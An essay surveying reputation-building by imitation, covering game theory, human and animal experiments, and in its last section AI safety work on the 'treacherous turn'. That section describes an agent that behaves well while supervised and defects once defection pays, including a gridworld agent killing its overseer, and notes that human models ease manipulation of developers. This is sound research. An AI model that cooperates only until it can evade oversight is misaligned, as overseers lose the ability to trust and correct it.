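The customer should buy premium if she expects high effort at least 80% of the time, basic if she expects it between 50% and 80% of the time, and go elsewhere otherwise. If the firm could commit to a frequency of high effort, it would earn the most, 3, by choosing 50% and selling the basic product.

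Now suppose she always buys whichever product would have earned her the most in total so far, starting with premium, and the firm knows this. The firm exerts high effort for 500 rounds and low effort for the next 500. Her totals change slowly, so she keeps buying premium until about round 625, then buys basic until the end. The firm's payoff averages about 3.6. An algorithm that shifted its purchases smoothly as the totals changed, as many no-regret algorithms do, would make nearly the same purchases.

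The customer finishes with 1,000. She would have got the same by always buying basic or always going elsewhere, and would have lost 500 by always buying premium. So she has no regret in the ordinary sense, although the firm cheated her in each of the last 500 rounds. The firm needed to know how she learns and how long the game would last, but its plan only specifies when to stop working.

A stricter kind of algorithm closes this gap by guaranteeing that the customer has no swap regret, meaning that she couldn't have gained much by replacing one product with another in all the rounds when she bought it. The customer in the example does have swap regret, because she would have earned 375 more by going elsewhere whenever she bought basic. If she had none, each product she bought would be close to her best response to the firm's average effort in the rounds when she bought it. The firm could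 then average no more than about 3 per round, the value of commitment, in each of those sets of rounds and therefore over the whole game, even if it knew her algorithm completely.

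## When copying fails because the observer does not learn as assumed

A Bayesian customer, unlike a no-regret learner, needs some idea of what a committed firm would produce. The case for copying assumes that her idea is right and that she sees enough of the record to recognise such a firm. If either assumption fails, a firm can copy perfectly and still not be believed.

### Customers who expect too much of an honest firm

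Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, studies customers who are wrong about the evidence a committed firm would generate. Real commitment is rare and hard to observe, so customers may hold a committed firm to an unrealistic standard. They might count an occasional complaint against a firm that is doing everything right.

In the product-choice game with public reports on quality, a report might be good 80% of the time after high effort and 40% after low effort. If customers know that the firm is self-interested, even a very patient firm can then earn at most 1.5 per period. Low effort saves the firm 1 and makes a bad report 40 percentage points more likely, so a bad report must cost it at least 2.5 in later business to deter low effort. But even with high effort, the firm gets bad reports 20% of the time, which costs it at least 0.5 per period on average and reduces its earnings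 from 2 to at most 1.5.

If customers think the firm might be committed to high effort, and correctly expect good reports 80% of the time from a committed firm, the standard guarantee raises a patient firm's payoff to nearly 2. If they instead expect 81%, the firm can't match that rate, because varying its effort only produces rates between 40% and 80%. Vong's first theorem shows that if no behaviour can generate the reports customers expect from a committed firm, a patient firm earns no more in any equilibrium than it would if customers knew it was self-interested. In the example, the firm earns at most 1.5, however small the customers' mistake is.

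The proof starts from how these customers describe the two types of firm: they describe a self-interested firm correctly and a committed one incorrectly. In the long run, a self-interested firm's reports therefore always fit the description of a self-interested firm better. Even if the firm exerts high effort every time, the odds customers place on its being committed halve about every 2,200 orders. Vong concludes that customers end up treating the firm almost as they would if they knew its type, so it can't earn more than it would if they knew.

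### Why the cap is doubtful

The reputation does shrink in this way, but the cap conflicts with the prediction-error argument behind the standard guarantee. That argument still works when customers are slightly wrong about the committed firm. If the firm makes high effort in each of *T* periods, then

total expected prediction error ≤ −log μ₀ + 0.00032 *T*.

The first term is the old limit, and the second is the error from expecting 81% when the truth is 80%. A customer buys the standard product only if she expects a good report at most 60% of the time, which is an error of at least 0.092. Over the long run, customers can therefore buy the standard product at most 0.00032/0.092, or 0.35%, of the time. So a very patient firm that always makes high effort averages at least 1.99 in every equilibrium.

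The same calculation for larger mistakes gives these floors:

| Good reports expected from a committed firm | Largest long-run share of standard purchases | Floor for a very patient firm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 0% | 2.00 |
| 81% | 0.35% | 1.99 |
| 85% | 10% | 1.80 |
| 90% | 49% | 1.03 |

A cap of 1.5 and a floor of 1.99 can't both be right. The error appears to be in the last step of the proof, where Vong claims that the firm can't get more than 1.5 once customers respond almost perfectly to what a self-interested firm actually does. Customers who correctly expect 80% also come to respond almost perfectly, so the same step would cap the firm at 1.5 in that case too. That would contradict the standard guarantee, which Vong accepts.

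The step doesn't account for how a tiny posterior can grow again. While customers expect high effort and get it, the odds that the firm is committed shrink by about 0.03% per order. If customers start to expect low effort and the firm keeps exerting high effort, the odds grow by about 40% per order, so customers can't withhold their trust for long.

If this is right, a small mistake about the committed firm hurts the imitator very little, while a large one can leave him with almost no guarantee. The cap might still hold for large mistakes, but it would need a different proof. The owner gains little in either case by knowing what customers expect. He can't reach 81% or 90%, and constant high effort brings him as close as he can get. At 90%, knowing what they expect might lead him to decide that a reputation isn't worth building.

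### Copying the firm that customers imagine

Vong's second theorem covers customers' mistaken expectations that the firm can match, and here a model of the customers is more useful. Suppose the committed firm makes high effort at random 60% of the time. Its reports are good 64% of the time, but customers expect 68%. A firm that makes high effort 70% of the time produces exactly 68%. By the theorem, a patient firm is guaranteed the payoff it would get if customers faced an imaginary firm committed to making high effort 70% of the time, which is 2.3.

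If the imitator studied a truly committed competitor and copied its 60%, he would lose this guarantee. He would hope for 2.4 because he would work less. But customers who expect 68% and get 64% make an error of 0.0036 per report, slightly more than the 0.0034 at which they can refuse the customized product. The prediction-error argument then no longer rules out every customer buying the standard one.

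So the owner does best to copy what customers expect from a committed firm, which real committed firms may not display. To work out the 70%, he has to know the standard customers apply. This standard is a fact about their beliefs, but it is neither their prior nor their posterior, and he needs it only once. If he could start again with new customers, he could also find by trial and error a share of high effort that works.

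### Buyers who learn mainly from one another

The counting argument also needs each customer to inherit the evidence that her predecessors saw. In Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, she doesn't. Each buyer sees what all earlier buyers chose, but she sees the quality of only the last *K* products. Pei has in mind markets in developing countries, where people can watch their neighbours shop but have few friends with time to describe what they bought. One example has these payoffs, with the seller's first:

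| | Buyer trusts | Buyer doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Low quality | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Pei constructs an equilibrium that starts without trust. The next buyer trusts the seller with a small probability *r* if the last product was good, and doesn't trust him if it was bad. Once one buyer has trusted him, he supplies high quality from then on and every later buyer trusts him too.

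Until then, a self-interested seller supplies high quality only a quarter of the time, so buyers are right to be wary. He mixes like this only if he is indifferent between high and low quality, which fixes *r* at (1 − δ)/(2δ). At a discount factor of 0.99, a good product wins trust about once in 200 tries, and at 0.999 about once in 2,000. He loses 1 on each try. A more patient seller minds the wait less but has to wait longer, and his average discounted payoff is zero at both discount factors.

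Buyers learn so slowly because earlier buyers' choices hardly depend on quality. If a buyer sees a good product and still doesn't trust the seller, later buyers can infer very little from her decision, and they soon can't see the product itself. Pei proves that such equilibria exist for any *K* and any sufficiently patient seller if the prior is low enough, so no finite memory rules the problem out. Longer memories do help. In this example, the construction works for priors below 10% if buyers see one past product, but only below about 1 in 177,000 if they see ten.

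A seller who always supplies high quality eventually succeeds, but too late to make up for his early losses. With a memory of ten products, his long-run average payoff is at least 1.73 in every equilibrium.

Even a perfect model of the buyers wouldn't solve the seller's problem. If he knew their posteriors exactly, he would know that his next good product has a 0.5% chance of winning trust, and that persisting is worth no more on average than giving up. He needs better evidence to show them. Pei proves that a seller with two actions is guaranteed his commitment payoff if each buyer has some chance of seeing a signal that only high quality can produce. A regulator could provide such a signal by inspecting a small share of products and giving the good ones an unforgeable certificate. Announcing only which products failed the inspection wouldn't be enough.

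### Buyers with short memories

Short memories don't always defeat a copying firm. In Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, customers see only how many times the firm took each action in the last *K* periods. They don't see the order, earlier customers' choices or how long the firm has been in business. Effort also has to cost the firm less when customers trust it, as when a better product needs less customer service. These payoffs fit Pei's assumptions:

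| | Customer trusts | Customer doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Low effort | 1.3, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A patient enough firm that always makes high effort then gets close to its commitment payoff of 1 in every equilibrium, even if customers remember only one period. With a 10% prior and a discount factor of 0.99, its payoff is at least 0.985 if customers remember one period and at least about 0.86 if they remember ten.

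The usual proof fails here because customers don't accumulate evidence. Pei's proof instead shows that a firm never finds it worthwhile to cheat on a spotless record and later restore it. To restore the record, it would have to work while customers distrust it, when effort costs 0.5. If trust is worth that much, the firm should have kept it when effort cost only 0.3. (The full proof also has to deal with the effect of each action on later periods.)

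A self-interested firm therefore cheats on a clean record at most once in its life. Since customers don't know how old the firm is, each thinks she is unlikely to have arrived in that one period. In the example, a customer who sees one period of high effort puts the chance of high effort now at 91% or more, so she trusts the firm.

The imitator can get this payoff without modeling the observer. But if he cheats on a spotless record, he should treat the decision as final. Pei contrasts this with a model by Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in which customers see the exact order of a firm's recent actions and effort costs the firm more when they trust it. In that model, firms repeatedly use up and rebuild their reputations.

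If memories are long, the firm may do better than by always working. Suppose it cheats once every ten periods and customers remember ten. Every customer after the first few sees one lapse, so she knows the firm isn't committed. But she doesn't know when the lapse happened, so she puts the chance that the firm will cheat her at only about 10%, and she still trusts it. The firm averages 1.03. An owner who looked only at the probability she assigns to the firm being committed, which is zero, might conclude that he had nothing left to lose and cheat every time. It is more useful for him to know how many lapses customers will tolerate, which he can learn from their purchases.

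### Records the firm can edit

Sellers on review sites sometimes bribe or threaten customers to remove bad reviews. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) models a self-interested firm that can erase any action from its record for less than the cost of supplying high quality. The honest type always supplies high quality and never erases anything. Customers see what remains of the record, but not the firm's age or how many actions it has erased.

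This gives customers a reason to discount a spotless record. A firm shows that it is honest mainly by having a long record, because a firm that erases its bad orders accumulates good ones more slowly. If firms typically survive for a very long time, customers expect an honest firm to have an enormous record and are suspicious of any firm whose record is still short.

Pei shows that this slow learning conflicts with the firm's incentives. The firm can always cheat, erase the evidence and keep its existing record. High quality is therefore worthwhile only if each good order raises customers' trust by a minimum amount, and trust can rise by that amount only so many times. If the firm's expected lifespan is long enough relative to its patience, convincing customers takes longer than these incentives allow. In equilibrium, the firm must then be willing to cheat at the start and leave the evidence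 in place, even though customers will never trust it again.

The firm's payoff is therefore at most (1 − δ)*c*/δ, where *c* is the cost of erasing an action. If *c* is 0.2 and δ is 0.99, this is about 0.002, compared with a commitment payoff of 1. The limit applies no matter how likely customers think the firm is to be honest. An honest firm with the same costs earns no more, so even perfect copying can't help.

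Patient firms still try to build reputations in these equilibria, and those that acquire a long enough record do very well from then on. But building that record costs almost as much as it later earns. An owner who could read customers' beliefs would learn that trying to build a reputation left him no better off than cheating openly from the first day.

Pei also lets honest firms commit to showing only part of their records. A long-lived opportunist still can't earn more than it could if no firm showed any record. That amount is close to zero unless customers are willing to trust a firm based on the prior alone.

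*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) finds a similar failure where nobody is unsure about types, so partners have no beliefs about types for a player to model. Players meet a new partner each period and can erase signals from their records. A player can always show the same record tomorrow that he showed today, so his prospects never get worse, and he cooperates only if doing so improves them enough. His prospects can improve that much only a limited number of times, so players with very long lives almost never cooperate.

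### Games that end before the observer is convinced

In games that can end early, the imitator's success depends on surviving the wait. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* shows that it also depends on what he expects to happen if he reveals himself.

One example is an endless chain-store game in which the monopolist earns 2 if an entrant stays out, 1 if he shares the market and 0 if he fights. His chance of surviving each period is 99% if nobody enters, 0.2% if someone enters and he shares, and 0.1% if someone enters and he fights. He earns nothing in a period he doesn't survive. If entrants always stay out, he can expect to earn 198 over his lifetime.

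Suppose first that entrants act only on their belief about his type. If he shares once, they know he is self-interested, and everyone enters from then on. Sharing is then worth about 0.002, while fighting gives him one chance in a thousand of the 198, or about 0.2, so he would fight if anyone entered. In the only equilibrium of this kind, entrants know this and stay away from the start, and he gets the full 198. He doesn't have to track their belief, because he plans to fight whatever it is.

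Entrants may instead respond to other features of the past. Suppose they would stay out after he had shared once and survived, because they expect him to fight from then on and to face constant entry if he doesn't. Sharing would reveal his type, but it is now the better gamble because it gives him a two-in-a-thousand chance of the later profits, worth about 0.4, while fighting is still worth 0.2. The first entrant expects him to share, so she enters, and he probably doesn't survive.

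The monopolist couldn't work out which of these situations he was in from the entrants' posterior alone, because the prior can be the same in both. He would also have to know how entrants will treat him after he shares. In the second situation, he would then have reason to stop copying the committed type, but stopping would raise his expected earnings only from 0.2 to 0.4.

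## Evidence from people and animals

The 1982 models assume a prior probability that a player is committed. Experimenters can set this prior in a laboratory by telling everyone the odds, and then record when the self-interested players defect. They can't tell an animal the odds, so they vary who is watching it.

### Borrowers who repay for longer than they should

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender knows how he treated the earlier ones. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, a thesis that reanalyses their data, gives the payoffs for one set of sessions. (This is a different Schmidt from the one who studied long-lived observers.)

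| What happens | Borrower gets | Lender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, borrower repays | 60 | 40 |
| Loan, borrower defaults | 150 | −100 |

Ordinary borrowers earned most by defaulting. Other borrowers had payoffs that made repayment their best choice, so they served as the commitment type. They made up one-third of all borrowers in one set of sessions, one-tenth in another, and none in a third set.

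A lender gains by lending only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79%. If a third of borrowers are honest, ordinary borrowers in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium always repay in the first three rounds and begin to default at random in the fourth. The real borrowers did default more often as the end approached, but they started defaulting later and repaid more often than in the equilibrium. Some lenders also lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which no lender in the equilibrium would do.

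Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment by supposing that lenders have a "homemade" prior, an expectation that about 17% of ordinary borrowers will behave honestly, on top of the announced odds. This raises the first lender's prior probability of honest behavior from 33% to about 44%, which delays the first default in the equilibrium from the fourth round to the fifth. A figure near 17% fitted all three sets of sessions, even the one with no honest borrowers.

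Borrowers defaulted roughly when a formula based on the observer's posterior predicted they would, but this doesn't establish that their timing depended on that posterior. Camerer and Weigelt inferred the 17% prior from the borrowers' own behaviour. They found the first round with a substantial number of defaults and calculated the prior that would make it the right round to start defaulting. This identifies the belief that would justify the borrowers' timing, but a borrower who had never thought about lenders' beliefs could have produced the same data.

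Participants would have had plenty of practice, since each session repeated the eight-round game roughly 70 to 100 times, judging by the number of games Schmidt analysed. Camerer and Weigelt concentrated on the last two thirds of each session because they assumed that people were still learning in the first third. Schmidt's estimates support this assumption. In the sessions without honest borrowers, his version of the homemade-prior model treated 48% of choices as random in the first third of the games, 34% in the middle third and 19% in the last.

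The first few games are the most informative about what an imitator has to represent. A borrower who could work out the lenders' posterior might time his default well in his first game, but one who learns from his earnings needs many games. The borrowers' slow improvement therefore favours trial and error, though not conclusively, because they were also getting used to the rules and the lenders were learning too.

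Some of the repayment may not have been imitation. Schmidt fitted a model in which lenders' homemade expectations are correct, so some ordinary borrowers act as if they preferred to repay. He estimated that about 20% of borrowers did so in the sessions with no honest borrowers. Statistical tests failed to reject this model in 11 of 15 sessions from two laboratory studies. A person who repays because he dislikes cheating doesn't have to decide when to defect, but until the last round his choices look just like those of a very patient imitator.

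### Making default less tempting

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested the equilibrium formula by reducing one payoff, the amount an ordinary borrower earns by defaulting. Before this change, their results were much like those of Camerer and Weigelt.

The equilibrium predicts that lowering the borrower's payoff from default won't make him repay more often, though most people would expect it to. As in the chain-store game, his odds in the random phase depend on the next player's payoffs, and the lender's payoffs haven't changed. The theory predicts instead that undecided lenders will lend less often, even though the borrower has less reason to cheat. With the original payoffs, a default gains him 90 now, and another loan would be worth 140 more to him than a refusal. Lenders must therefore lend with probability 90/140, or 64%, to leave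 him indifferent between repaying and defaulting. If default paid, say, 100 instead of 150, that probability would fall to 40/90, or 44%.

Schmidt reports that both predictions failed. Borrowers responded to the change in their own payoffs, and lenders didn't lend less. Neral and Ochs describe the response as opposite to the one predicted, and found that homemade priors of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed couldn't explain it.

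When Schmidt estimated the homemade prior using every round of the later games, it was no longer constant:

| Sessions | Share of ordinary borrowers whom lenders expect to act honestly |
|---|---|
| 1988, no honest borrowers | 20% |
| 1988, a tenth honest | 19% |
| 1988, a third honest | 7% |
| 1992, original payoffs | 6% |
| 1992, smaller reward for default | 30% |

The estimates for single sessions ranged from 5% to 55%. The jump from 6% to 30% in the 1992 sessions suggests that the estimated prior partly reflected an effect that the model left out. Schmidt concluded that people build reputations in these games, but that the best adjustment to the prior depends on who is playing. A model without reputation, in which each kind of player chooses each action with a fixed probability, fitted much worse than the models with homemade priors.

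Neral and Ochs therefore give good evidence against one version of the belief-based view, in which the imitator uses the posterior to calculate his odds of defecting, as the equilibrium prescribes. They don't rule out a rougher use of beliefs. A borrower might repay more often because he thinks lenders can see he has little to gain by cheating and will trust him more. But he might also repay more often merely because he noticed that default now paid less, without considering lenders' beliefs. The experiment also differed from the earlier one in ways that could matter. The game lasted six rounds, the borrower faced one lender throughout, and the experimenters repaid automatically on behalf of honest borrowers.

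### Fighting when there is no strong type to copy

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran a laboratory version of the chain-store game in which one monopolist faced a series of different entrants over eight periods. Weak monopolists commonly fought every entrant in the early periods, whether or not the experimenters had included some strong monopolists.

Monopolists without a strong type to imitate weren't copying anyone in the room. They may have thought that a few fights would frighten entrants, or tried fighting and found that it worked. Either explanation is compatible with the copying view, at least for the early periods. Schmidt notes that homemade priors wouldn't explain how play departed from the equilibrium here, and *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* also reports important departures from more general equilibrium models of the same kind.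 An entrant might still have vaguely suspected that some people enjoy a fight, and the monopolist might have counted on that suspicion. We can't tell whether he did from the entry and fighting decisions alone.

*Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, an experiment on chain-store and buyer-seller games, found that reputation builders were also more predictable than they would be in equilibrium, so their past behaviour was more useful to observers than theory implies. Long-run observers, who would meet the same player again, had more reason to test him because they could use what they learned in later rounds. They did challenge reputation builders significantly more often than short-run observers, whereas in equilibrium the kind of observer makes no difference. We would expect regular behaviour from people who follow a habit or a fixed stopping point, but someone who tracked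 observers' beliefs and randomized badly would also look regular.

### Players who teach

A borrower could look ahead without using the concept of a type. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, working paper 2000, published 2002) compared players who only learn with players who anticipate how others learn.

Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) is a learning rule that keeps a score for each option. The score rises with the payoffs the option has earned and, usually by less, with the payoffs it would have earned when the player chose something else. Experience counts for less as it ages. A purely adaptive player follows his scores. A sophisticated player forecasts what the adaptive players will do, and if he is also farsighted, he chooses today's action partly for its effect on their later choices. Camerer and colleagues call this strategic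 teaching.

In the lending game, the borrower, as the teacher, needs to forecast how likely lenders are to lend after each action he could take. Suppose two rounds are left, he has a loan, and he will default on any loan in the last round. He thinks the last lender will lend with probability 90% if he repays now and 20% if he defaults. Repaying is worth 60 now and 136 on average later, for a total of 196. Defaulting is worth 150 now and 38 on average later, for a total of 188, so he should repay. If he thought repaying would win him the last loan only 80% of the time, repaying would be worth 182 and he should default. The calculation is the same whether lenders lend because they think he is honest or because lending has recently paid off.

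Camerer and colleagues found that adding sophisticated players improved on the purely adaptive model, and that a model with teaching predicted behaviour better than a noisy version of the standard model with types. In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005) later fitted a simpler version to 28 sessions of repeated trust and entry games, where it did much better than the standard equilibrium models. They estimated that most of the long-run players were sophisticated and the short-run players became more sophisticated with experience.

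This counts against the idea that human imitators only copy, or only repeat what was profitable in the past. It is weaker evidence that they track a posterior, since the teacher in this model predicts the actions of learners who have no beliefs about types. The estimates also come from choices, and after fifty games, a borrower who has learned from his own profits to repay early may behave very much like one who worked out in advance how lenders would react.

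### The round in which people defect

Much of the later work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When everyone knows the number of rounds, people cooperate until near the end, although backward induction implies that nobody should ever cooperate.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) comes closest to changing the prior directly. The experimenters controlled whether subjects could build a reputation and manipulated their beliefs about whether the opponent was irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the equilibrium prediction. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each player is both imitator and observer. A player who thinks her opponent may reward cooperation has a reason to cooperate even if she never considers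 what he believes about her. The manipulation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of her beliefs about his beliefs.

Individual behaviour in such games was also less regular than the averages. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) found that only about a quarter of their subjects played in a way consistent with reputation building.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combines a new experiment with a reanalysis of earlier ones. With experience, subjects settled on threshold strategies, in which they cooperated up to a certain round as long as the other player did, and defected from then on. Among pairs who cooperated, the first defection came earlier as they gained experience. These strategies are history-based rules, and the threshold moves much as it did for the firm whose customers learned from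 one another.

The unravelling may stop before it reaches the first round. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The typical first defection moved earlier for several days and then settled. Mao and colleagues attribute this to about 40% of subjects, who kept cooperating even when it reduced their own earnings. If so, the self-interested players had a real committed type to imitate, and could learn from ordinary play how long imitation was worthwhile. Both studies fit the trial-and-error view well, but neither rules out that subjects chose their threshold by guessing when the other player expected them to defect.

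Giving one player private knowledge of when the game will end helps a little to separate these possibilities. In *Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Experiments without a Commonly Known End*, Bruttel and colleagues (2012) left players uncertain about the length of the game. Cooperation lasted closer to the final round than when everyone knew the length, and many players kept cooperating after learning privately how many rounds remained. Had they followed a rule such as "defect three rounds before the end", they would have stopped as early as players in the ordinary game. They may have seen that a partner who didn't know the end was near had no reason to defect yet, so they could safely wait. That would mean they used the partner's beliefs about when the game would end, not beliefs about anyone's type. They may also have liked cooperating, or been slow to act on the news.

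### Cleaner fish

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called clients, but it prefers to eat the protective mucus on their skin. Biting off mucus harms the client, which may leave, and other clients waiting nearby can see what happened. The cleaner's problem is much like the firm's in the product-choice game, where eating parasites corresponds to high effort and eating mucus to low effort.

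Bshary (2002), in *Biting cleaner fish use altruism to deceive image-scoring client reef fish*, found that some cleaners cheated much more often than others. Clients approached cleaners they saw cooperating and avoided those they saw cheating. The frequent cheats nevertheless behaved altruistically towards their smallest clients, from which they had little to gain, and exploitative visits followed. These cleaners seem to gain trust by helping small clients, then use it to exploit clients that offer them more.

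If that is right, these cleaners do more than imitate an honest cleaner, because they also choose when to stop. But they can see everything they need to make that choice. "Be gentle with a small client, then bite the next large one" is a history-based rule that either natural selection or a cleaner's own experience could have produced. Observations of this kind also can't settle whether the cleaner is gentle with the small fish in order to attract the large one.

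In two later experiments, researchers controlled the audience. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2006) first showed that clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperate than near one whose behaviour they didn't know. They then trained cleaners in artificial feeding tasks to feed more cooperatively when an onlooker's response depended on what they ate. This directly supports the trial-and-error view, because the fish learned the behaviour from its consequences during the experiment.

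*Cleaner wrasses Labroides dimidiatus are more cooperative in the presence of an audience* (Pinto, Oates and colleagues, 2011) reports that cleaners immediately treated their current client better when another client was there to watch. The speed of the change shows that the fish didn't have to learn the response from scratch in the laboratory, but not that they understood what the onlooker would conclude. A wild cleaner can have as many as two thousand client visits a day, which gives it many chances to learn that biting has worse consequences when a second large fish is near.

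*Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest claim for the fish. Cleaners often work in male–female pairs, and the male may chase a female whose cheating drives a client away. The experiments varied whether a partner could see the cleaner feeding, and cleaners took account of this when they had the chance to cheat. McAuliffe and colleagues compare this ability to one found in primates and regard it as a component of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others.

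A cleaner fish that responds to a partner's line of sight is using something more specific than the partner's presence. But what a partner can see is a fact about the scene, and the cleaner could simply learn that cheating has no consequences when something solid stands between them. To credit it with anything like a posterior, we would also need evidence that it tracks what the partner concluded from earlier sightings. An experiment could look for this by letting a cleaner cheat in front of one client and out of sight of another, then presenting both clients to it in identical circumstances. If the cleaner worked harder to win back the first client, it would at least be remembering which client had seen what. None of these four studies changed a client's opinion of the cleaner while keeping the visible scene the same.

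### Children, chimpanzees and autistic adults

Evidence from chimpanzees complicates any simple link between understanding others and managing a reputation. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) gave five-year-old children and chimpanzees opportunities to help or to steal, sometimes while a member of their own group watched and sometimes alone. The children shared more and stole less when another child watched, while the chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not they were watched.

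The children's behaviour fits the belief-based view, and Engelmann and colleagues interpret it as an attempt to influence how others judge them. It could also have a simpler explanation, because by the age of five children have often been praised for sharing in front of people and got into trouble for taking things in front of them. The experiment had no later round in which children could benefit from the good impression, so it can't show whether they know when to stop maintaining it.

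The chimpanzees' result isn't good evidence that they can't represent what others know. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, found that a low-ranking chimpanzee prefers to go for food that a dominant rival can't see. So chimpanzees can apparently take another's view into account when there is food to win. They may not care what a groupmate thinks of their generosity, or may have no reason to care if groupmates don't treat them differently afterwards. Comparing them with cleaner fish suggests that the benefit an animal gets from an audience matters more than its general intelligence, since clients choose their cleaner and a cleaner with a bad reputation loses meals.

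Research on autism bears on the same distinction between ability and motive. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) asked a small group of autistic adults and a matched comparison group to make real donations to charity, with and without an observer in the room. The comparison group gave more when someone was watching, and the autistic group didn't. Both groups did better on an attention task when the observer was present, so the autistic adults had noticed her and responded to her. Izuma and colleagues concluded that the autistic adults lacked the ability to take into account what others think of them.

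If this conclusion were right, it would be the best evidence that people manage their reputations by representing beliefs, because the mere presence of a person in the room affected the attention task but not the donations. But the conclusion assumes that a failure to give more reflects an inability. Someone may know that a stranger would approve of a larger gift but not want that approval enough to pay for it. Someone may also have a rough idea of what the stranger thinks without using it in this task.

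Cage, Pellicano and colleagues (2013) tested this alternative with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults in *Reputation management: Evidence for ability but reduced propensity in autism*. The autistic adults again gave no more to charity when watched. Some participants, however, learned that the observer would receive their gifts and could later give money in return. In that condition both groups gave more when watched, although the effect was smaller among the autistic adults. The prospect of getting money back was enough to make the autistic adults respond to being watched. They could have been thinking about the impression they were making, or expecting that people tend to repay gifts.

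## Evidence from learning machines

Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that model people as little as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network and developers who check each design before it is built. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the developers probably is good, but if it does model them, the design may look good only because the system has learned what they tend to approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them or hide activity from them.

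How much safer an AI system would be without human models depends partly on whether an imitator must model the observer's beliefs. If it must, such a system couldn't behave well only until defection became advantageous, but it might do so if trial and error can find the timing. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge a mild version of this problem. Developers who find a flaw will change the system and try again, so over many rounds they end up favouring systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its inspectors, because it acts less often.

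### Link and the shopkeeper

Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the worry about a "treacherous turn" to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used the term for an AI system that cooperates with people until it is powerful enough to pursue its own goals. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong built a toy model of this with characters from a video game. An agent called Link wants hearts. A shopkeeper wants crystals dropped into a hole, and he has a machine that produces a heart when Link delivers a crystal. Link could get more hearts by seizing the machine, so the shopkeeper surrounds it and himself with ice.

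The map contains a bow that can break the ice and also kill the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper has a kill switch that stops Link at a heavy loss of hearts, but he doesn't want to ban the bow, because some of the crystals are behind ice. In a world this small, he could protect himself by stopping Link whenever Link came within range carrying the bow. In a more complicated world, he might not know that Link had one.

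Trazzi (2018), in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*, programmed a version of the game with these rewards:

| What Link does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks up a heart | +1 |
| Shoots at the shopkeeper, who survives | −10 |
| Tries the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive | −100 |
| Shoots at nothing or walks off the map | −1 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, Link has a bow that kills the shopkeeper with half of its shots. He then receives a better bow that always kills the shopkeeper. The map resets whenever Link picks up a heart, so he has to deal with the shopkeeper again to get the next one. With the first bow, he can expect to miss once before he succeeds, losing 10 to gain a single heart. He loses almost nothing by killing the shopkeeper with the second bow.

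Link learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. After 2,000 episodes, Link delivered crystals for the first 100 steps and killed the shopkeeper every time after that. Trazzi notes that Link can see which bow he has, and that the penalties forced him to behave while the shopkeeper was a threat, so he had neither "modeled" the supervisor nor "concealed" his intentions. He was following a history-based rule that switched when the bow changed.

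The shopkeeper in this game has no beliefs about whether Link is honest, so 100 steps of good behaviour don't make him more trusting. The better bow arrives at step 100 whatever Link has done. In a reputation game, the imitator's good behaviour creates the opportunity he later exploits, but Link only has to wait. The experiment therefore shows that a learner with no idea of other minds can behave well while misbehaviour carries a large penalty and stop when the penalty becomes small. It leaves open whether such a learner could find the right moment when that moment depends on how much trust it has earned. Testing that would require a shopkeeper who starts with a prior about Link and lowers his guard as his confidence grows.

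### A memorized route and a learner that stopped looking

Ashcraft and colleagues confirmed Trazzi's result and then found that Link had memorized one exact sequence of actions. When they changed his starting position, he failed completely. This shows how narrow a history-based rule can be, but it provides little evidence about timing in particular. A different starting square spoils every later move in a memorized route, including the harmless ones, so we can't tell from the failure whether Link's decision to wait for the better bow would have carried over to a new map.

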